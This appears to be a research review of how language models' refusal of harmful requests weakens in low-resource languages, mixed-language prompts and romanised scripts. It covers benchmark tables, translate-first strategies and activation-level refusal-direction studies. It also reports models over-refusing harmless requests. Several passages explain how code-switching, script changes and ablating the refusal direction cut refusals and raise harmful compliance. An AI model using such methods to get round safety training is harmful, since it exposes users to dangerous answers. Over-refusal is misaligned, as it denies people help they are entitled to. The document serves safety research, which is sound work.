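Tests of more capable models suggest that the gap can close. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 for safety, both on English requests and on requests in all four languages it covers. The four-language score includes English, so comparing it with the English score understates any gap. Each language has the same number of requests, so the average for the other three can be calculated from the two scores.

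| Model | English | All four languages | Other three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached the maximum in both columns. However, perfect scores can't show small differences between languages, and the test covered only four languages, far fewer than Migone's 79. For most of the other models, scores differ much less between languages than between one model and the next. An operator worried about safety in several languages might gain more by changing the model than by adding a translator.

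Speech models also give unsafe answers more often outside English. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight systems on spoken requests in five languages. On average, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models caused most of the gap, while the commercial systems stayed at or below 3.1% overall. Voxtral, an open model, reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points above its English rate. Spanish and French have plenty of training data, so a lack of data can't fully explain the gap.

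Results differ among open text models, even within a family. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English requests with translations and with versions rewritten to suit local cultures. On one set of requests, Olmo's unsafe compliance rate rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, while the Llama model tested was most vulnerable in English. Cultural rewriting made Apertus-8B comply more often in every language shown, but it made the other models comply less often in most languages. Tests with translated requests and tests with culturally rewritten ones therefore can't replace each other.

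### Would translating into English restore refusal?

A direct test would give a model the same Somali requests twice, once as written and once machine-translated into English, and compare refusals, unsafe answers and over-refusals. None of the studies above reports this comparison. ASHABot's developers did something similar with Hindi health questions, but they counted "I don't know" replies instead of refusals.

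Researchers have measured how models respond to requests in English. We can use those figures to estimate the effect of translating first if we make two optimistic assumptions, that the translation preserves whatever makes the model refuse and that the model treats machine-translated English like any other English.

On that basis, Dahir's four models would go from refusing between 5% and 60% of the Somali requests to refusing between 83% and 100%. Unsafe compliance would fall to zero for Llama and Gemma and stay at 4% for Qwen. For Aya it would rise from 4% to 17%, because translation would let it understand and act on requests that it couldn't make sense of in Somali. A team that tracked only Aya's refusal rate would see an improvement and miss the increase in harmful answers.

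Translating first would probably make some models less safe. The Grok configurations without a reasoning step complied almost twice as often in English as in Bengali, so translating Bengali requests into English could nearly double their unsafe answers. No one has measured this, but it follows from the same reasoning that makes translation look attractive for Llama.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how good a translator must be for translating first to increase refusals of unsafe requests. On XSTest, a test set that contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that look alarming, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. If the translator preserves the harmful meaning in a share k of the unsafe requests, and the model refuses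 97.5% of those and none of the others, the refusal rate after translating first is 0.975 × k. This beats the direct rate once k passes about 71% for Turkish and 83% for Bengali. Many translators could probably manage that on short, clear requests.

The same model refused only 7% of requests in Somali, so even a poor translator would raise its refusal rate. But a translator as error-prone as the one Martos and colleagues tested in Somali would also make the service's ordinary answers worse.

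The English figures may be too optimistic. Researchers usually write test requests in English and then translate them into other languages, so the English versions are original text. A real Somali message would reach the model in the unnatural English of a translation. Dahir points out that models may also have been trained on these public English requests, or close paraphrases, in which case they would refuse them more reliably than a new request with the same meaning.

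Many services also give the model documents or web pages along with the user's question, and translating the question leaves these in their original language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept the request in English and changed the language of the retrieved page. Commercial models refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. For small open models, the rate fell from 21.6% to 14.1%, while for mid-sized open models it hardly changed, from 31.6% to 33.4%. A service that translates questions into English but searches Swahili documents could therefore lose some of the refusals that translation was meant to add.

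### Harmful intent lost in translation

Translation can distort a harmful request, and the test sets themselves contain examples. Zhang and colleagues used a collection whose creators had described its translations as native-quality. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, about 11% in all. One of the worst changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". Another changed a request about drugging someone's drink to one about stealing a drink.

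Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps between languages, although severe mistranslations were more common among the most extreme cases than overall. Most of the overall gap must therefore have other sources, including the models themselves.

If a product's translator made the same mistake in the other direction, a user asking how to hot-wire a car would receive advice about heating one. The model would not refuse, but the answer would be harmless. A translation that keeps the substance of a request but removes the signs of bad intent is more serious, because the model may then give a full answer, which the product translates back for the user.

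Some evidence suggests that translation can obscure a request's intent without any outright error. Native speakers examined 30 requests that were perfectly translated but had extreme results in one language. They attributed 12 of those results to cultural or conceptual differences, such as American slurs or institutions that mean little elsewhere. In five of the 12, the translated request came across as less threatening, less specific or different in formality. The sample is tiny, and the requests had been translated from English into other languages. Translating a user's message into English can probably obscure intent in the same way, but these ratings don't measure how often that happens.

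Some local dangers may never have been easy to recognize in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated English tests miss harms rooted in particular cultures. They cite a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Translating the question into English may not help if the product has no familiar English name or if the model has the facts wrong. Nearly all the refusal rates above come from requests first written in English, so they provide little evidence about such dangers.

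### Harmless messages made to look harmful

Translating first could also change how often a product refuses harmless requests, and for some models this may be its main benefit. In the XSTest comparison, Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests at about the same rate in every language. But its refusal rate for requests that were safe but sounded alarming was 6.4% in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the other 11 languages. Dahir found the same problem in Somali, where Aya refused 34% of harmless requests, Qwen 12%, Gemma 4% and Llama none, although almost none of Llama's answers were helpful.

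If translation were perfect, translating first would reduce Qwen's over-refusal to its English level. But a real translator would make some safe requests seem harmful enough for Qwen to refuse. In the language where Qwen over-refused least, translating first would stop helping once these errors made it refuse about 7% of the safe requests it would otherwise answer. In the language where it over-refused most, the limit would be about 18%.

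Those figures apply to questions chosen because they look dangerous. Most messages to a farming or health service don't look dangerous, so over-refusal should be much rarer there, with or without translation. Messages that mention poison, bleeding, overdoses or suicide for good reasons are most at risk. A mistranslated pesticide question could lead a model to refuse a farmer who wants to know how to store the chemical safely. None of these studies measured how often a translation step causes such refusals, and a team that tests only harmful requests would not detect them.

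## What happens to refusal when a message mixes languages or scripts?

Mixing languages usually makes models refuse somewhat fewer harmful requests, but the size of the effect varies widely between tests. In some, refusal hardly changes, while in others the refusal rate falls below 20%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers count replies that neither refuse nor give harmful help. Changing the script, such as by typing Bangla in Latin letters, can affect refusal more than mixing languages does, and the effect depends on whether the model can read the result.

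Researchers showed in 2024 that harmful requests mixing several languages could draw more unsafe answers than the same requests in English.

### Four ways of altering a request

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compares mixing with other changes to the same requests. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The researchers took 385 harmful requests in English and wrote a harmless twin of similar length and structure for each. They used Google Translate to produce versions in 18 languages and sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for each. Tier 1, which includes English and Spanish, has the most data, and tier 4 has the least.

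| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Translation | The whole request in the other language |
| Code-switching | An English sentence with the words that made it harmful in the other language |
| Script change | The translated request in different letters, usually Latin ones |
| Repeated translation | The request after a round trip through English, which makes the wording less natural |

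This gives 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts, half of them harmless. The refusal results come from the 27,720 harmful prompts. Ifebi and colleagues also used the pairs to study the models' internals.

All three models became much less likely to refuse between tier 2 and tier 3.

| Model | Refusing, tier 1 | Refusing, tier 2 | Refusing, tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
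| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These percentages seem to count combinations of language and condition, not individual requests. Tiers 2 and 3 each have four languages and four conditions, or 16 combinations, and every figure for those tiers matches a whole number of sixteenths (5/16 is 31%, for example). If that reading is right, Llama's 31% in tier 3 means that it mostly refused in five of the 16 combinations, not that it refused 31% of requests. Refusal rates for individual requests show a similar drop, however. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of translated requests in tier 1 and more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4.

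The tier 4 result for Aya is harder to interpret. Ifebi and colleagues say it complied in 95% of that tier, but they also report that it refused all but about 35% of translated requests there, and nearly all of them in some languages after a script change.

Refusal depended less on a language's tier when requests mixed languages than when they were fully translated. In three tier 4 languages, Llama and Aya failed to refuse between 42% and 85% of the mixed requests. In two of those languages, Llama failed to refuse at least 97% of fully translated requests but 82% to 85% of mixed ones. Aya failed to refuse 62% of mixed requests in the same two languages, well above its tier 4 average for translation. Keeping most of a sentence in English therefore preserved some refusals in Llama but apparently not in Aya.

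Changing the script had the most uneven effect. Llama failed to refuse 15% of Hindi requests after ordinary translation, 48% after repeated translation and 99% when they were written in Latin letters. When the researchers rewrote French requests partly in Cyrillic letters, the failure rate fell to zero.

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more here than the amount of training data, but one result casts doubt on that explanation. A tier 4 language in the test already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should change little apart from accent marks. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the translated requests in that language and refused all the romanised ones. Something besides script must have contributed, perhaps the software that converted the text.

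Software translated the replies into English, and a classifier called WildGuard labeled each one as a refusal or not. Any reply not labeled a refusal counted as a successful attack. Ifebi and colleagues excluded replies that were very short or in an unexpected language, but a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject or a reply asking what the user meant would pass those checks.

### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

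Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer team's tests of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, with harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The team based the requests on recent news so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training, and native or near-native speakers checked the wording.

Many replies fitted neither of the usual labels. Tiny Aya sometimes answered in the wrong language, translated the request instead of responding to it, or wrote something incoherent. The team put these replies in a third category, "confused".

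Tiny Aya refused 66% of the requests and gave confused replies to about 30%, which leaves roughly 4% that were harmful. The same results can therefore look very safe or fairly unsafe, depending on whether confused replies count as safe.

| Scoring rule | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful replies count as unsafe | 96% | 4% |
| Every reply except a refusal counts as unsafe | 66% | 34% |

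*Minionese* used the second rule, which can greatly inflate a result, as Dahir's Somali test showed. The 99% figure for romanised Hindi may also include many replies in which Llama misread the request, so it is an upper limit on unsafe compliance.

The first rule errs in the opposite direction, by giving a model credit for failing to understand. As with the Somali replies, it is unclear whether a model that understood more would refuse these requests or carry them out. Confusion also doesn't show that a model's safeguards are intact, since about 45% of replies were confused in versions that the volunteers had further trained on harmful English examples.

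The project is unfinished, and the team reports percentages without saying how many requests they are based on. The exact figures may change, but the need for a third category doesn't depend on them.

### Bangla in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated harmful answers from other bad ones. The study tested six models on 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bangla script, in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, and in Latin letters. Some prompts were merely offensive and deserved a useful answer, while the rest asked for harmful help and called for refusal or safe redirection. Two language models judged the replies, and a third settled their disagreements.

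| Average of six models | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies | 78.3% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

Mixing languages made little difference. Writing requests in Latin letters (romanisation) produced many more inappropriate replies but did not raise the average rate of unsafe compliance, because the rate rose in four models and fell in the other two. It rose from 44.2% to 53.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, for example, and from 24.3% to 29.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell from 32.0% to 17.8% for Command A+ and from 39.8% to 21.9% for TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla.

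Command A+ and TigerLLM had probably stopped understanding the text once it was in Latin letters. On the offensive prompts, the share of suitable answers fell from 71.0% to 25.2% for Command A+ and from 75.8% to 32.8% for TigerLLM. Romanisation thus seems to have weakened the safeguards of models that could read it and to have made the others both less useful and less dangerous.

Kabir and colleagues generated the romanised and mixed versions automatically and did not check them by hand. Real users' spelling varies much more, so models may understand even less of it. The pattern may also not hold in other languages. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models labelled harmful content more consistently in romanised Urdu than in Urdu script, although it included only one romanised dataset.

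### Mixed languages in speech

Mixing languages had a much smaller effect in spoken requests when one of the languages was English. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine speech models on 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of those languages, with roughly half the words from each language in a pair. A speaker of all five languages checked the sentences and the synthetic speech. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, unsafe answers and off-topic answers.

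| Average of nine models | Refused | Off topic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% |
| English and another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% |

Mixing in English lowered refusal by about two points, and the change in unsafe answers was small enough to be due to chance. With two other languages, refusal fell by almost 12 points, while off-topic answers rose by about seven points and unsafe answers by between four and five.

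Even the larger drop may not come entirely from mixing. The single-language average includes English, in which models usually gave the fewest unsafe answers, and the pairs without English lack that advantage. A fairer comparison for a request that mixes French and German would be the same request in French alone and in German alone.

Poor comprehension can't explain the whole result either. Ceccatelli and colleagues also gave the models 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. The models carried out 70.9% of them in one language and 55.7% when the requests mixed two languages other than English, so they did understand mixed speech less well. That alone should have made unsafe answers rarer too, but they became more common. This suggests that the models understood some requests well enough to help but failed to recognise that they should refuse.

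Results again varied widely between models. When prompts mixed two languages other than English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.7% to 7.9% and GPT-4o's from 6.8% to 16.8%. Voxtral gave unsafe answers nearly half the time with or without mixing. SALMoNN, an open model, gave fewer unsafe answers with mixing, but it could barely transcribe speech and refused 61.8% of harmless requests even in a single language.

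The evidence that refusals fell is stronger than the evidence that unsafe answers rose, because human reviewers hardly ever confused a refusal with an unsafe answer but often disagreed about whether a reply was unsafe or merely off topic. They disagreed especially about language pairs that didn't include English.

### Why the effects differ so much

How mixing languages or scripts affects refusal depends partly on the model. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four newer text models the same 190 harmful requests in English and in eight mixed versions. Each mixed version kept an English sentence frame but translated some phrases into Chinese, Spanish or both.

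| Model | Refused, all English | Unsafe, all English | Unsafe, worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 11.1% | 25.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version, while Mistral's refusal rate fell as low as 73.7%. Picking the worst of eight mixtures exaggerates the effect a little, but it is still too large to dismiss for the other three models. The results also show that mixing can weaken refusal in languages with plenty of training data.

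Refusal also depends on which words change language. Zhou and colleagues divided each request into a phrase saying what the model should produce and a phrase containing the harmful subject. Mistral's refusal rate was 13.7 percentage points lower when the harmful phrase was in Spanish than when the output phrase was. Gemini and DeepSeek also refused less often when the harmful phrase was in Spanish in three of four comparisons, by about five points, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The harmful phrase was usually longer, so the amount of Spanish text may explain some of the difference.

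This helps explain why *Minionese* found larger effects than *SpeechJBB*. *Minionese* always translated the harmful words and included languages that small models handle poorly. *SpeechJBB* mixed words throughout the sentence and used only major European languages.

The two studies also count failures differently. Counting every non-refusal as a failure is a tolerable approximation for a capable model in familiar languages, but it can be badly wrong for a small model that struggles with the text. When a request combined English, Spanish and Chinese, Gemini refused 84.7% of the time and gave unsafe help 11.6% of the time, so up to three quarters of its non-refusals were harmful. For Tiny Aya, the share was only about one in nine.

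Even studies that count unsafe answers may disagree because they use different judges. In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues had two language models label the same Gemini replies. One labeled 6.4% of them as unsafe help and the other 17.4%, though their refusal labels matched closely. A ten-point difference between two studies could therefore come entirely from their choice of judge, so comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

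### Replies in the wrong language

Confusion about language also affects harmless requests. In *OLA*, six annotators read requests that mixed Korean and English and chose the language they would expect the answer to be in. For example, they usually expected an English answer to an English question containing a few Korean nouns. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 24.4% of such questions and Gemini 3 Pro to 21.7%. Both models almost always replied in Korean when the question was mainly Korean.

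The models could write in either language, since they nearly always used the right one when the prompt named it. Otherwise, they seemed to choose a language based on superficial clues, such as the share of Korean letters and the language of the last word. The problem also occurred with Chinese. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time when an English question contained Chinese nouns.

For more than 92% of the requests, the annotators said they would reject an answer in the wrong language or specify the language next time. A general rule in the model's instructions raised Gemini's success rate from 21.7% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. Developers therefore need to test such a rule on the model they use.

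None of these results measure refusal directly, because the requests were harmless. But a reply in a different language from the question could still undermine other safeguards. If a product chooses the reply's filter by the language of the question, it may send Korean text to an English filter. Users may also receive warnings in a language they read poorly.

Automatic checks can miss smaller errors in replies. *The Invisible Gap* describes a Gemini 2.5 Flash answer that was meant to be in romanised Telugu but contained a Russian word. Software that compares meanings scored it 0.81, while a native speaker gave it 3 out of 12.

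### Ordinary bilingual users and testers

Nearly all these refusal rates come from requests by testers, who usually used software to mix the languages. None of the studies measured how often models refuse harmful requests that bilingual people wrote naturally.

Natural mixing is more orderly than random word replacement. According to rules described by Gupta and colleagues, speakers tend to switch languages where the grammar of both fits, and they avoid switching between a word's root and an ending that can't stand alone. Kabir and colleagues used software that replaced about 40% of the words in each Bangla prompt without following such rules. Their mixed prompts may therefore have been harder to read than real messages, although real messages contain slang and misspellings that the software didn't produce.

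*Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language prompts that people wrote themselves, but its participants were trying to make image generators fail. They may have mixed languages differently from people who just want an answer.

When harmless requests mix languages, the main problem seems to be off-topic replies. In *SpeechJBB*, models refused 24.6% of harmless requests in one language and 27.3% of those that mixed two languages other than English, while off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The requests dealt with sensitive subjects such as hacking and fraud, so both problems should be less common in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues found no clear change in over-refusal when they moved the foreign words from one phrase to another, but they tested only 50 harmless requests.

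Attempts to fix the problem can make models refuse many more of these users' harmless requests. Ceccatelli and colleagues told the speech models to work out any mixed or unclear request in English and check the user's intent before answering. Across the nine models, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of about 8 percentage points, while refusals of harmless ones rose by about 33. GPT-4o changed most, going from refusing 10.8% of harmless requests to 89.3%. The instruction resembles translating first, but it also included a check for bad intent, so translation may not have caused the extra refusals.

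## Why does refusal weaken across languages?

Refusal probably weakens because models learn from much less text in most languages than in English, and because developers give them far fewer examples of refusals in those languages. Researchers disagree about how this affects the model. It may fail to detect that a Swahili request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. A model that fails to detect the harm needs the request translated into a language it understands better, but a small adjustment may be enough if it already detects the harm.

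Researchers can study this only in models whose internal calculations they can inspect, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small by current standards. It may not apply to the largest commercial models.

### English-heavy training and fragmented words

Models learn to refuse from examples in safety training, and most of those examples are in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, note that open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters get no explicit safety training in African languages.

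Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers estimate how much of it is in each language from that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) call a language high-resource if its share is above 1% and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. This comparison can't show whether the gap comes from a shortage of ordinary text or a shortage of safety examples, because the same languages usually lack both.

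The way software splits words may also weaken refusal. Before a model processes a message, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Common English words often stay whole, while words in other scripts may be split into many pieces. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that models link these pieces only weakly to the idea of harm, so refusal training transfers poorly.

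*The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose, in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. Only 12 of those results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Languages with little training data also tend to have more tokens per word, so the results don't show whether the lack of data or the extra tokens lower accuracy.

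*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of tokenisation and a language's share of the web by measuring the internal pattern behind a model's usual assistant behaviour. The pattern was weaker and less like the English one in languages with more tokens per word. After the analysis accounted for web share, tokens per word still predicted the pattern's similarity to English but not its strength, while web share predicted both. Tokenisation may therefore contribute, but it doesn't explain all of the difference between languages, and the study did not measure refusal.

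*IndicSafe* (2026) rules out script coverage as a source of safety differences because two tokenisers produced no unknown tokens in any of 12 languages. This is weak evidence, because the tokenisers belonged to models other than the chatbots under test, and a tokeniser can split a word into many pieces without any piece being unknown.

Hindi is better evidence against tokenisation as the main cause. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) note in *The Latin Substrate* that newer tokenisers such as Llama 3's split Hindi's Devanagari script into byte-level pieces. Romanising Hindi should reduce this splitting and, if splitting alone weakened refusal, lead to more refusals. But in *Minionese*, Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer Hindi requests once they were romanised.

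### The refusal direction

At each layer of its calculations, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that separate different kinds of prompt.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that largely controlled refusal in English. Removing it from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

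Ifebi and colleagues calculate this refusal direction from English prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered:

refusal direction = (mean activations of refused prompts − mean activations of answered prompts) ÷ (length of that difference)

The division gives the direction a length of one. A prompt's projection is how far the prompt lies along this direction. It equals the sum of the prompt's activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. In this simplified picture, the model refuses when the projection passes a threshold.

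Suppose activations had only two numbers, and refused prompts averaged (1.6, 1.2) while answered prompts averaged (0.4, 0.3). Dividing the difference, (1.2, 0.9), by its length, 1.5, gives the refusal direction, (0.8, 0.6). An English request at (1.0, 1.0) has a projection onto this direction of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.4. If the model refuses when the projection is above 1.0, it refuses this request. The Swahili version, at (0.1, 1.2), has a projection of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.8, so the model answers it.

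A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, could still detect harm in both versions. If the second number is below 0.5 for harmless prompts in both languages, a probe that checks only that number will flag both the English request (1.0) and the Swahili one (1.2). The activations contain the information, but too little of it lies along the direction that triggers refusal. If the Swahili request were instead at (0.1, 0.2), among the harmless prompts, neither the probe nor the refusal threshold would catch it.

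### A direction that many languages share

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English refusal direction also controls refusal in other languages. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and calculated directions from the difference between the two. Removing the English direction made models comply with many more harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, generally raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction cut compliance to near zero in most languages.

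This evidence is causal, because changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. It shows that languages in which a model reliably refuses share much of the refusal mechanism, but it doesn't explain why refusal fails in other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute weaker refusal outside English to harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together, which weakens the signal for refusal. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, scored higher than German, at 0.32, even though Llama refused far fewer requests in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts formed a compact cluster, which raised the score without separating them well from harmless ones. If they are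 right, the score alone can't support their explanation.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with Belarusian and two languages that have less data. The results for Belarusian were much like those for English. Removing the direction calculated from Belarusian raised compliance with harmful English requests from 5% to 93%, while removing those calculated from the other two languages raised it to only 6% and 33%. Qwen seldom refused in those two languages, so their directions may contain little information about refusal.

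Adding the English direction still cut compliance from about 90% to just over 40% in both languages, compared with a drop from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The refusal mechanism seems to be partly available even in languages that rarely trigger it.

### Harm detected without a refusal

Ifebi and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped sharply in their third tier of languages, even though the models' activations still carried information about harm. They trained probes on the activations to distinguish harmful prompts from their harmless twins. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 in each of the first three tiers, meaning that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

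In the fourth tier, which has the least training data, that information itself weakened, and in two languages the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that harm fails to trigger refusal in the middle tiers, while in the lowest tier the model may not represent the harm at all. Swahili is in the third tier, but the models separated its harmful and harmless prompts much less clearly than those in the tier's other languages.

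An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. The harmful and harmless versions of each prompt differ in a few words, so a probe might learn to recognize those words instead of harm. Ifebi and colleagues didn't alter any activations to see whether refusal changed, so their evidence is correlational.

Aziz and colleagues ran a tougher test on 23 languages. They calculated one direction from harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, then used it unchanged in the other 13. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. Harmful prompts had lower projections onto this direction in low-resource languages, like the 0.8 in the Swahili example.

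Adding the refusal direction restored refusal in many low-resource settings, but it took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. This is consistent with a refusal signal too weak to reach a threshold. However, the same kind of addition can make a model refuse harmless requests, so restored refusal may show only that the mechanism works in a language, not that a weak signal caused the original failure.

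A more selective version of the test is more convincing. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, and added the direction only to prompts it flagged. Across six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless requests rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

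The failures that remained had different causes in different models.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier flagged it, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

The paper's title therefore oversimplifies the results. Most of Gemma's remaining failures were detection failures, at least as measured by this classifier. In Qwen, most of the remaining failures persisted even after the researchers added the missing signal, so something else must also have prevented refusal.

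*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) separated detection from refusal more directly in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction from refused and answered ones. The harm direction was similar in English and five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the middle layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The refusal direction was almost unrelated to the harm direction and became strong only in the last layers.

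Adding the harm direction at each generation step made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the matched harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse 13% of the harmful requests. Because the harm direction had so little effect on harmless requests, the model must already have represented the two kinds of request differently. But detection was weaker in the Indian languages, where the harm direction had a length of 22 to 25 before scaling, compared with 37.4 in English.

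### Under 10% of the English signal

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference between unsafe and safe prompts in English, without scaling it to length one, and measured how much of it appeared in the same difference in another language:

share retained = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

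The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The share falls if the other language's difference points in a different direction from the English one or is shorter. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the share retained was 27%, which implies that the Swahili difference was about 0.27 ÷ 0.46 = 59% as long as the English one. Even if it pointed in exactly the same direction as the English one, a difference of that length would retain only 59%.

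That 27% was the highest figure. Nearly all other combinations of language and model retained less than 10%, and several were negative, meaning harmful prompts moved slightly away from the English refusal direction. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was about 1%. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these languages.

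The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The models often repeated themselves or switched language, so a low probability of refusal may partly reflect poor command of the language. The tokeniser split Amharic into so many pieces that it may have distorted the measurements. The models still aren't safe, since Mistral wrote a fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request.

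### Where the findings conflict

These studies use similar terms for different measurements.

| Study | Prompts used to find the direction | What the study measured | Changed activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful and harmless, in several languages | Whether one language's direction controls refusal in another | Yes |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Refused and answered, in English | Whether probes detect harm in each language | No |
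| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful and harmless, in ten languages | Whether one direction detects harm elsewhere and restores refusal | Yes |
| Oppong and colleagues | Unsafe and safe, in English | How much of the English difference survives in another language | No |

A weak signal can still be easy to detect. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 units apart on average along a direction in English but only 0.8 units apart in Swahili, so that Swahili retains 8% of the English signal. If the Swahili projections in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, a random harmful prompt will still score above a random harmless one about 92% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.92. The finding that less than 10% of the signal survives can therefore be compatible with an AUC above 0.85.

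We should even expect low retention if a model detects harm without acting on it, because the English difference probably includes preparation for a refusal as well as recognition of harm. In a language where the model doesn't refuse, only the recognition would remain.

The negative figures are harder to reconcile. If harmful prompts have lower average projections than harmless ones, the direction should usually do worse than chance at detecting harm. Oppong and colleagues report a negative figure for Amharic in Llama, but Aziz and colleagues found detection far above chance in every low-resource language they tested, including Amharic in a similar-sized Llama. The two studies used different prompts, derived the direction from different source languages, and examined different layers of Llama (16 and 10).

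The choice of layer could matter a lot, because a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that the languages share. In Ivanova's experiment, the refusal direction from one low-resource language was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer where English refusal was clearest, but resembled it more in later layers. For another language, the resemblance peaked earlier. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same prompts, models and layers.

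Oppong and colleagues also believe that the models encode harmful concepts without passing them to the refusal mechanism. They cite cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts. But they calculated the vectors for both versions by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, which raises the similarity. The fluent Swahili answer is better evidence that a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it.

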